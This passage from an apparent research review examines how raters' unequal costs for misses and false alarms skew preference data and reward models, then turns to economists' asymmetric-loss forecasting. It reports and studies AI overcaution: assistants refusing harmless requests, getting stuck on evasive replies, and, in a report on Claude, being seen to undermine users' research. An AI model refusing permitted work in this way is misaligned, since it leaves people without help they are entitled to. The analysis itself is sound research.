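Two gaps contribute to the error in the running example. The first is that the raters are more cautious on average than the designer. Their average cost ratio is 5, and a single rater with that ratio would choose the refusal 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a rater at the designer's ratio of 3. Even a perfect summary of the raters' views would therefore still favor refusing. The second gap comes from the Bradley–Terry fit, which gives 56% where the average rater would have given 60%. Theorists have concentrated on this second gap.

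*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, with hidden context such as raters' unequal costs, no method can always determine which response has the higher average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. A comparison records which response a person preferred but not by how much. In the paper's example, an AI adviser on university admissions learns from students whether to mention a grant for poor families. Most of the students are well off and slightly prefer not to hear about it, and their votes outweigh those of the few who need the grant to afford university. The proof covers raters who always choose the response they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of models with noisy choices, so the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula does not solve the problem.

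Pooling labels from raters with different cost ratios can produce a model that is less cautious than its average rater. Suppose 70% of raters have a cost ratio of c = 1 and 30% have c = 29, and the chance of harm is still 20%. The refusal's average advantage across all raters is then more than 1. But the strict raters can't do more than choose the refusal every time, and the refusal wins only 46% of the pooled comparisons, so the answer gets the higher reward.

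Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this as a hidden weighting. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that the standard fit weights each person by the variance of their choices, so someone who picks the refusal half the time has the most influence and someone who always picks it has almost none. They propose a different loss function. The usual loss fits the percentage of raters who chose each response, while theirs depends only on whether the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the recorded choice. When people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response most people prefer in each pair also has the higher average utility, so the sign estimator recovers the correct ranking.

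They tested it on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real survey respondents, who compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard fit disagreed with the population's true average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. This is encouraging for differences in taste, but there are two reasons to expect less for differences in costs. First, cost ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very strict raters could easily skew the distribution, as in the example with c = 29, where the majority and the average favor different answers. Second, even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't help a designer who disagrees with it. In the pool with ratios of 1 and 9, the sign estimator would also rank the refusal first.

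Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the gap between the fit and the average can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how sharply people's choices follow them. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

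$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so some population would get only 40% of the utility it could have had. The bound rises with β because people who choose almost deterministically reveal less about how strongly they feel. Standard RLHF can do much worse. Its worst case grows exponentially with β once a KL penalty limits how far the model may move, and it has no limit for some ways of choosing the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted rival would beat in a head-to-head vote, attains the best possible bound. All these results describe the worst possible population, and the loss with an ordinary pool of raters may be much smaller.

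Instead of seeking a single compromise, a designer can train a model that responds differently to different groups of users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and prove that their model attains the same bound within every group at once. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This approach suits users who want different things from an assistant, but it is less useful for hired raters because the designer may not want to pass their caution on to anyone.

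Shirali and colleagues found that when raters differ, the fitted ranking depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. In an example with two types of user and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changed which of the other two ranked first. Using utilities estimated from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, they found that changing the mix of sampled options could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions. Adding a batch of bad answers to a preference dataset might therefore change how the model ranks a refusal against a good answer, even if nobody's opinion of either has changed.

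Shirali and colleagues also argue that, if one reward has to serve everybody, the natural choice is an average across types, and any other weighting needs a strong justification. A designer's cost ratio amounts to such a weighting. To bring the average of the pool with ratios of 1 and 9 down to 3, the designer would have to count each rater with a ratio of 1 three times. The designer can't identify those raters from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to partly correct the gap between the fitted reward and the average.

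### Why corrections for random flips miss the bias

Developers know that preference data is noisy, and researchers have proposed many training methods to cope with it. Most assume that some fraction ε of the labels has flipped at random, in either direction. If q is the share of raters who would choose the refusal without errors, the recorded share is

$$\tilde{q} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1 - q)$$

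Random flips pull the recorded share towards 50% but can't push it past 50% as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. At the designer's ratio, raters would have chosen the refusal 40% of the time. Flipping a tenth of their labels would raise that to 42%, and no flip rate below one half would produce the 56% in the data.

A correction based on this formula therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, it raises the recorded 56% to 57%, because it treats the lenient raters' votes as part of the noise. After optimisation with λ = 0.1, the odds of refusing rise about 17-fold, instead of 9.5-fold without the correction.

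The error that would turn 40% into 56% is one-sided, with about a quarter of the votes for the answer becoming votes for the refusal and none going the other way. Nishimori and colleagues consider one-sided noise, such as an annotator favouring GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They argue that it is equivalent to symmetric noise, because a developer can swap the two responses in a pair and reverse the label without changing its meaning. This argument works for an error tied to position. If raters leaned towards whichever response appeared on the left, shuffling would put the refusal there half the time, and it would win about 43% of the comparisons, still a minority. But a preference for refusals or for GPT-4 follows the preferred response to whichever side it appears on.

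Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes error rates don't depend on the particular pair. Their experiments couldn't have shown what happens when this assumption fails, because they created noise by flipping up to 40% of labels at random. Under those conditions, their method held up better than standard direct preference optimisation.

Other work doesn't assume a fixed error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that disagreement in preference data is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, where differences in cost should also appear. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and the rewards the model implicitly assigns them. They designed these features to stay the same when the two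 responses are swapped, so the estimated rate can differ between pairs but is the same in both directions within a pair. To get from 56% back to 40%, the method would have to estimate that 78% of the labels on that pair were flipped. It has little basis for that estimate because none of the features identify which response is the refusal.

Xu and colleagues attribute most noise to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, that corrupt a sound judgment. A cautious rater's label is not corrupted in this way, and other raters with the same costs would agree with it. A method that looks for labels out of line with the rest therefore has no basis for flagging hers, especially on a topic where most raters are as cautious as she is.

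## What preference and safety data show about raters' caution

If raters prefer refusals too readily, a model trained on their choices should refuse too often. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described assistants that did, and traced the problem to how they collected human feedback. Neither company reports asking its raters how they weighed a miss against a false alarm. It is therefore an inference that this weighing caused the excess refusals, and the raters' instructions are usually a simpler explanation.

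### Anthropic's evasive assistant

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' comparisons, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could get stuck giving replies like "I can't answer that" for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) attributes this behavior to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful messages.

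The crowdworkers were probably doing what Anthropic had asked. For the harmlessness comparisons, their only instruction was to choose the more harmless response, and few replies are more harmless than one that contains no information. Lenient and strict raters should both have picked such a reply, because the instruction in effect set the cost of failing to help at zero, which makes the cost ratio infinite and the threshold 0%. Bai and colleagues agree that this wording probably produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. They add that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply at each step of a conversation may also have contributed. Inattention is a poor explanation, since careless choices would have weakened the preference for evasive replies.

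A later evaluation comes closer to an experiment on costs. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the finished models and told them that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to one that dodged the question, so a false alarm now counted against a model. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of the assistant trained on human labels fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the assistant was becoming more evasive. But the workforce had also changed, from workers hired mainly through Upwork and MTurk to workers from Surge AI. Bai and colleagues used the new instruction only in these tests and did not train a reward model on labels collected under it, so nobody knows how much of the evasiveness better instructions would have removed.

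Anthropic instead replaced the harmlessness raters with a language model that used written principles to choose between responses. The model supplied about 183,000 comparisons, which Anthropic combined with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. When Anthropic trained it for too long, though, it became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, so the wording of the instructions mattered for the model rater too.

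### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that raters with imprecise instructions fall back on personal biases, which may make the trained model overly cautious. In one of their experiments, some raters tried to help suicidal users by favouring responses that gave a US hotline number, mistakenly assuming that the users would be in the US. The number would not have helped anyone in another country.

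Their alternative starts from a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each type of request, the policy states whether the model should refuse briefly, decline with empathy or comply. The team broke this policy down into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology or criticises the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for a response c to a prompt p is then

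$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. The features φ are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the weights w determine how much each feature counts. The team fitted the weights so that ideal responses would score higher than clumsy ones, and clumsy ones higher than those with forbidden content. It needed human labels for only 518 responses, and it used those labels to tune the grader's prompts.

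Mu and colleagues compared this with two other models, one trained on helpfulness data alone and the other on the same data plus human safety ratings. The safety raters had spent months on similar work and had detailed guidelines. They rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a perfect refusal earned a 7 and forbidden content earned a 1. Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

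| Training data | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of responses that were safe and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. It weights the two equally, which is why the model with the most unsafe responses outscored the model with none. A designer might weight them differently. Training on human ratings instead of the rules led to 12.3 percentage points more over-refusal and 2.7 points fewer unsafe responses. Anyone who considers a point of unsafe responses more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal should therefore prefer the model trained on human ratings. On the team's automated tests, that threshold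 is about 2.

The experiment doesn't show that cautious raters caused the 15.3%. Switching from ratings to rules replaced people with a model, and overall scores with narrow yes-or-no questions. It also put the judgments directly into the reward instead of using them to train a reward model, and it changed the example answers used for fine-tuning. Any of these changes could have reduced over-refusal. In another run, on a smaller model, the team added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings. Over-refusals fell by about 16 points, so the rules could offset the excess caution, whatever its cause.

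An earlier failure in the same project reveals more about causes. The first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The team found that only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating. The reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data had this effect even though it made up just 1% of the training set. To fix the problem, the team replaced one imperfect response to each harmless request in the data with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. The 15.3% comes from the corrected version.

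The raters could have judged every response correctly and still produced the first model. They chose which responses to sample, and their instructions asked for variety without saying that some of the responses to harmless requests should be refusals. Shirali and colleagues found that the fitted ranking depends on which responses a developer includes, so we would expect this kind of problem. A developer who saw only the trained model might well have concluded that the raters were very afraid of misses.

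Inaccurate grading can also look like caution. Mu and colleagues repeated the training with smaller graders, whose accuracy on the yes-or-no statements ranged from 94% for the largest to 44% for the smallest. The models trained with weaker graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests, even though the policy and the relative weight it gave to the two errors had not changed.

### Raters who contradict themselves

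Both companies report averages over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues studied individual raters in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They compared each person's scores for prompts with similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

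People who contradicted themselves more often gave lower harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore raised the average score and flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts, presumably most of them from harmless to harmful. A developer who drops unreliable raters as routine quality control could unintentionally make the pool stricter.

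Unequal costs don't explain this result very well, because they give no reason to expect a strict threshold to be steadier than a lenient one. Inattention explains it better. Someone who answers at random will average about 50, so if most of the prompts deserve more than 50, careless raters will seem lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. That rules out raters who ignored the task, but people with only a vague opinion might also drift towards the middle of the scale.

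The scale may account for part of the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 will rarely give two scores that far apart, and so looks consistent just by being strict. A rater who scores almost everything below 10 would look equally consistent, so the effect depends on how many of each the dataset contains. The dataset also had only seven pairs of sufficiently similar prompts. The correlation is good evidence that unstable judgments lean in one direction, but weak evidence about the costs behind them.

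Some ratings reflect no real judgment. In PRISM, another preference dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical content very different scores, and attributed 25 of them to the lack of any real opinion. Fear of misses is not a plausible explanation for such ratings. The researchers also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

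A rater might also be consistent on any given day but change over weeks of work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models how this could affect a reward model by letting the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the rater's state, such as calm or distressed. The reward model then learns an average over the states in which people happened to work. More labels would average out random changes, but not a strain that most raters share. Agreement checks would miss a shared strain, because raters under it would still agree with one another.

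This remains a hypothesis. The framework includes five predictions and a pilot study design, but no measurements. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who rank AI responses. The framework's proposed warning sign in a trained model is unusually intense emotional validation, which has little to do with refusals. Even if raters did become stricter under strain, costs might not be the cause. Someone who has spent all morning reading abuse may expect the next item to be abusive, which raises their estimate of the probability of harm without changing their threshold.

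### Stricter and more lenient groups

Raters can also be too lenient. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. They recruited similar numbers from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

Rastogi and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects a verdict by repeatedly drawing small panels from one group and comparing them with panels drawn from everyone else. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category (bias, violence and sexual content) that panels of men passed. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that panels drawn from everyone else passed.

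A rater with a lower threshold would flag more of every kind of content, as the women's panels did. Extra flags on bias images in particular suggest that the raters knew something others didn't, such as how to recognise a stereotype about their own group. But people may also think it worse to miss an insult to their own group than to miss other harms, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from these ratings. However, the gaps between groups were wider when Rastogi and colleagues asked people how harmful they found an image themselves than when they asked how harmful others would find it. This favours experience over caution, because a rater who was simply quick to say "harmful" should have given that answer to both questions.

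Training in a safety policy did not make raters stricter. The majority vote of policy-trained raters flagged 24% of the images and often passed bias images that the more diverse panel considered harmful. Two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also often passed such images. The study's design exaggerates this leniency somewhat. Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided the policy raters, giving priority to those that most of these raters had passed but the submitter had called unsafe. They also used the higher of each panel member's two harm scores, which makes the diverse panel look stricter.

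### Model judges

Language models that act as raters also have thresholds. A model's prompt and training determine how it trades one kind of error for the other. Its cost ratio only describes that trade-off, because a model does not face consequences for its mistakes as a person might.

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, compared GPT-4o's safety verdicts with people's on 152 responses. GPT-4o agreed with people on 98.2% of safe labels but was significantly stricter about what counted as unsafe. Strictness also varied between models given the same prompt: GPT-4o rated 90.8% of one system's responses safe, while Claude Opus rated 95.3% safe. In OpenAI's experiment, the automatic labels were more lenient than the human ones. They classed 2,855 of 5,871 training prompts as ones the model should answer, compared with 2,679 for the human labels. The gap is small,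 and it could mean that the people were too strict or that the labelling model was too lax.

The usual agreement statistics would not reveal such differences. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 responses, most of them from tests in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.64, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised it to 0.67, so many of the disagreements concerned borderline cases, where judges with different thresholds should disagree. But kappa is the same whether the model or the people flag more, so it can't show which side is more cautious.

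Different thresholds explain only part of the disagreement between judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges often disagreed about the same output. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Language and writing style also affected how consistent a judge was. If a judge changes its verdict when only the style changes, it is reading the evidence inconsistently, and adjusting its threshold would not fix that.

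### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal has become rare on older tests but is still common on harder ones. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of harmless prompts from public test sets (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models answered nearly every prompt in the classic sets. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

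Specialist questions produce more extreme results. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models the same set of biology research prompts, ranging from harmless to dual-use, and found overall refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the test's designers wrote as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A low threshold for refusal would raise both rates, but the rate for borderline prompts would still be higher. The reverse pattern suggests that the model was responding to something other than risk, perhaps particular words or types of task.

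Any single score for over-refusal also depends on how its designers weigh the two errors. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that averages the rate at which models refuse harmful requests and the rate at which they answer harmless ones. The company gives the first rate more weight because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. The index leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. Raters with unequal costs should disagree most on those subjects, so a good score on the index is weak evidence about the distortion that pooling their labels could cause.

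Refusals by a finished product may have nothing to do with preference data. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, Jordan found that a separate classifier made most of the refusals attributed to Anthropic's Opus 5. Companies also limit some abilities on purpose. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes complaints in November that Claude was undermining users' machine-learning research. Anthropic attributed this to overcaution, a term that describes the behaviour but not its cause. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when the model is in use, but said that it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. Only the older explanations from Anthropic and OpenAI give a cause in the training data, and they point to instructions and missing examples.

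### From a rater's costs to a reward model

No published study appears to have measured individual raters' cost ratios in preference data and then traced their effect on a reward model. One obstacle is the data, because estimating a rater's threshold requires knowing which labels came from the same person and having some independent measure of which items were harmful. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets open to researchers often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because raters in the more widely used datasets rarely see the same output twice.

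Even with suitable raters, the effect on training would need a separate test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. Mu and colleagues followed human ratings through to a trained model's refusals, but they treated their raters as a single group. The closest work on measurement is probably Bakalar and colleagues' study of bullying labels at Facebook, which did not involve a reward model.

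## How economists explain biased and scattered forecasts by unequal costs

Economists have long studied unequal costs among professional economic forecasters. These economists have an advantage over researchers who study raters, because the correct answer eventually becomes known. They can soon compare a forecast of next quarter's inflation with the published figure, whereas researchers who study raters may never learn whether a doubtful output was harmful.

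These comparisons have puzzled economists because forecasters who read the same statistics disagree widely, and many of them err in the same direction for years. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, has collected predictions about the US economy every quarter since 1968. In the third quarter of 2004, 29 participants predicted US inflation for the following quarter. Their forecasts ranged from 0.88% to 3.94% a year, and actual inflation was 1.98%.

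Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, propose that forecasters face different costs when they are wrong. A union that uses a forecast in wage talks loses real pay if inflation turns out higher, while an employer that bases raises on it loses if inflation turns out lower. Their advisers could hold identical beliefs and still have reason to report different numbers. Capistrán and Timmermann cite an experiment in which people estimated the price of a car. Those on the buyer's side, for whom overestimates were more costly, tended to guess low, and those on the seller's side tended to guess high. They also cite a finding that Japanese exporters expected the yen to fall while importers expected it to rise. This is weaker evidence, since exporters profit from a cheap yen and wishful thinking would produce the same pattern.

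The survey leaves room for such differences because its questionnaire asks for a forecast without specifying whether that means the average, median or most likely outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that the best number to report depends on how the forecast will be scored. A forecaster who expects to be scored on squared error should report the average. In one simulated example, a forecaster scored on percentage error does best by reporting a number barely above zero.

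### Linex loss

Economists usually assume that a forecaster's loss is the square of the error, so that guessing 2 points too low is exactly as bad as guessing 2 points too high. The best forecast is then the expected value, and its errors average zero. Capistrán and Timmermann instead use Linex loss (short for linear-exponential), which Hal Varian introduced in 1974. If e is the actual figure minus the forecast, the loss is

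$$L(e) = \frac{1}{\varphi^2}\left[\exp(\varphi e) - \varphi e - 1\right]$$

When φ is positive, the loss from forecasting too low grows exponentially with the size of the error, while the loss from forecasting too high grows almost in proportion to it. A negative φ reverses this, and a φ close to zero makes the loss nearly symmetric. The parameter plays much the same role as a rater's cost ratio, except that the ratio it produces changes with the size of the error. With φ = 1.5, the loss from a forecast one point too low is 2.7 times the loss from a forecast one point too high. For two-point errors, the ratio is almost 8.

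To find the best forecast f of an outcome y, set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to f to zero. This gives

$$E\left[\exp(\varphi(y - f))\right] = 1$$

Suppose the forecaster's beliefs about y follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The expectation on the left then equals exp(φ(μ − f) + φ²σ²/2), which is 1 only if the exponent is zero. Solving for f gives

$$f^* = \mu + \frac{\varphi}{2}\sigma^2$$

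The forecaster reports the expected value plus a safety margin that grows with uncertainty. A forecaster who is certain of the outcome has no reason to add a margin, just as a rater who is certain that an output is harmful will flag it whatever the cost ratio.

Now take two forecasters who both expect inflation of 3%, one with φ = 1.5 and the other with φ = −1.

| Variance | Forecast with φ = 1.5 | Forecast with φ = −1 | Gap | Average |
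|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 3.125% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.5 | 3.25% |

The two forecasters expect the same inflation throughout, and only their shared uncertainty has changed. Someone who took these numbers as their beliefs would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about inflation and that their disagreement had doubled.

Averaging the two forecasts removes most of the bias but not all of it. For any group of forecasters who share the same beliefs, the average forecast misses the expected value by half the mean φ times the variance. The mean φ here is 0.25, so the average is 0.125 too high at a variance of 1 and 0.25 too high at a variance of 2. As with raters, recruiting more forecasters from the same population would not help. The bias disappears only if the costs happen to balance. (How to weight forecasters when they do not is a question for forecast combination.)

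### Sixty-two forecasters of US inflation

Capistrán and Timmermann tested this model on the 62 people who had made at least 30 inflation forecasts in the survey between 1968 and 2004. Government statisticians revise their inflation figures for years, so they compared the forecasts with both an early version of each figure and the final one. The forecasts were on average about a quarter of a percentage point too low. Of the 62 forecasters, 37 had a statistically significant bias against the final figures and 31 against the early ones.

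These biases nearly cancel out in the average because some people guessed too high and others too low. Over the whole period, a standard test of the mean forecast found no evidence of bias (p = 0.55). A developer who checked only the pooled labels of a group of raters might likewise miss the biases of individual raters.

Capistrán and Timmermann next estimated each forecaster's φ. They first assumed rational expectations, meaning that forecasters' beliefs are right on average. Any lasting error must then come from forecasters' costs, and the formula above converts that error into a φ. Under this assumption, they could reject symmetric loss for 53% of the forecasters using the final figures and 50% using the early ones. They then allowed each forecaster a constant bias, a fixed tendency to guess high or low regardless of uncertainty. Only error that moved with uncertainty now counted as evidence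 of unequal costs, and the rejections fell to 27% and 26%. So about half of the apparent evidence for unequal costs depended on assuming that forecasters had no other persistent bias.

The estimated asymmetries were modest. When estimated from the final figures with no constant bias, φ was between −0.85 and 0.98 for the middle half of the forecasters, so the two in the worked example have more lopsided costs than most.

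The model also makes predictions beyond bias. To test them, Capistrán and Timmermann used a GARCH model to estimate how uncertain inflation was in each quarter. In a GARCH model, a large surprise in one quarter raises the expected size of the next quarter's surprise.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasters disagree more when inflation is more uncertain | Uncertainty accounted for 28% of the variation in the spread of forecasts |
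| Each person's successive errors tend to go the same way | Significant for 56% of forecasters with final figures and 43% with early ones, always in the predicted direction |
| The difference between a person's one-year and one-quarter errors follows the difference in uncertainty | Significant for 67% with final figures and 69% with early ones |
| People who forecast high in one decade do so in the next | Rank correlation of 0.71 between the 1980s and the 1990s |

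The second prediction follows because uncertainty fades slowly. A forecaster who adds a large safety margin this quarter will add a similar one next quarter, and so will tend to repeat the error. The last prediction follows if a person's φ is stable and constant biases do not change the order. Although the correlation was 0.71, its p-value was only 0.04, which implies that very few people had forecast often enough in both decades to be included.

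The first prediction is the most distinctive, and one version of it fit the data well. Given the estimated range of φ, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecasts should roughly equal the variance of inflation. From 1979 to 2004 the two series were close, with a correlation of 0.72. The model did less well on the average error, which also rose with uncertainty, but uncertainty explained only 4% to 10% of its variation, depending on the version of the test.

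A change around 1982 is harder to explain. Of 29 people who forecast both before and after that year, 24 went from guessing too low on average to guessing too high. Unequal costs alone can't produce this reversal, since a forecaster with a negative φ should guess low in every period, only by less when uncertainty falls. Capistrán and Timmermann therefore combine unequal costs with a constant tendency to guess high. In their account, unequal costs pushed these forecasts down by more than the constant tendency raised them before 1982. That downward push shrank when inflation became much steadier, with its variance falling from 2.28 to 0.75.

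This explains the direction of the change but does not so easily explain its size. Among the 13 people whose bias was significant in both periods, the median φ was −0.5, and after 1982 they guessed too high by 1.04 points on average. With a φ of −0.5, a constant bias large enough to explain that figure would also have made them guess too high before 1982, which they did not. Under the model's formula, φ must be about −1.4 or lower to reproduce both facts. A few of the 13 may have had a φ that low, but the typical member did not.

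### Estimating costs and rationality together

For decades, economists took biased forecasts as a sign of irrationality. The usual test checks whether a forecaster's errors average zero and are unrelated to anything the forecaster already knew. Rational forecasts have both properties under squared-error loss, but a rational forecaster with unequal costs can fail the test.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) reversed the procedure in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*. They assumed the forecaster was rational, worked out which costs would make the forecasts optimal, and then checked whether any costs could do so.

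Their simplest loss function makes the cost proportional to the size of the error. Each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs α, and each point by which it falls short costs 1 − α. Suppose the forecaster considers raising the forecast slightly. The change costs 1 − α per point if the outcome is going to fall below the forecast and saves α per point if it is going to land above. The two balance when

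$$(1-\alpha)\,P(y < f) = \alpha\,P(y > f), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P(y < f) = \alpha$$

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that the outcome has a probability α of falling below. If the forecaster considers a shortfall c times as bad as an excess, α equals 1/(1 + c), the same expression as a rater's threshold. When c = 4, the best forecast has a 20% chance of being too high.

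This makes α easy to estimate. If a forecaster has been optimising with constant costs, α is the long-run share of outcomes that fell below the forecast. A share by itself can't reveal whether the forecaster was rational, because some α will match any share. Rationality requires more, namely that

$$E\left[v\,(\mathbf{1}(y<f) - \alpha)\right] = 0$$

for every v that the forecaster knew at the time. The symbol **1**(y < f) is 1 if the outcome fell below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Setting v = 1 gives the share just described. Setting v to last year's error adds the requirement that outcomes fall short just as often after a bad year as after a good one. With several such conditions and one unknown, a single α may not satisfy them all, even allowing for chance. In that case no costs of this form can make the forecasts rational. The same logic applies to raters' labels when the correct answers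 are available.

Elliott and colleagues applied the method to government budget forecasts by the IMF and the OECD. The IMF data covered the G7 countries from 1976 to 1995, which gave only 20 forecasts for each country and horizon. In its current-year forecasts, the IMF overestimated the deficits of Italy, Japan, the UK and the US in 15 or 17 of the 20 years, which correspond to α values of 0.25 and 0.15. If this happened because the IMF weighed the two kinds of error unequally, it considered underestimating one of these deficits between three and six times as bad as overestimating it. The OECD data covered four countries, and its current-year forecasts for Germany and Italy also showed significant asymmetry.

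Elliott and colleagues then tested rationality under both assumptions, with several sets of background information for each country. They rejected rationality in 36 cases when they required costs to be symmetric, but in only seven when they estimated α from the data. With a second loss function, in which costs grow with the square of the error, the same change reduced the number of rejections from 40 to seven.

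Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because α can absorb any steady bias. A forecaster who is always too pessimistic, for whatever reason, will fail the first test but may pass the second. With about 20 observations, the test could also miss a good deal of irrationality. The results show only that unequal costs could explain the IMF's errors. The IMF tended to underestimate Canada's deficit, so anyone who explains the errors by costs must also explain why the IMF would have worried about one mistake for Italy and the opposite mistake for Canada. Political pressure might be the reason, but the data contain no measure of it.

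Demetrescu and colleagues re-examined the published version of the work in 2020 and largely upheld its conclusions, according to FORRT's *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also found that the European Commission's apparent costs had become more symmetric over time.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) is a larger study, covering forecasts of US output growth by 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. Close to 30% of the participants failed the test of rationality under symmetric loss. When the test allowed for unequal costs, about 5% failed, which is the share expected by chance if everyone were rational. The costs needed were again modest, and they suggested that most forecasters minded overpredicting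 growth more than underpredicting it. Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person. They also prove that the traditional test can make the opposite mistake and pass an irrational forecaster, because the effects of misused information and unequal costs can cancel out and leave errors that look rational.

Economists can also test forecasts without choosing a loss function. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, consider a variable whose expected value changes while the uncertainty around it stays constant. If a forecaster's loss depends only on the error, the best safety margin is the same every time. The forecasts may be biased, but one error should not help to predict the next. If one-period errors still come in runs, the forecaster is wasting information, whatever the costs of error. US inflation does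 not meet the constant-uncertainty condition because its uncertainty has varied so much, and Patton and Timmermann offer a different family of tests for such cases.

### One forecast, many possible costs

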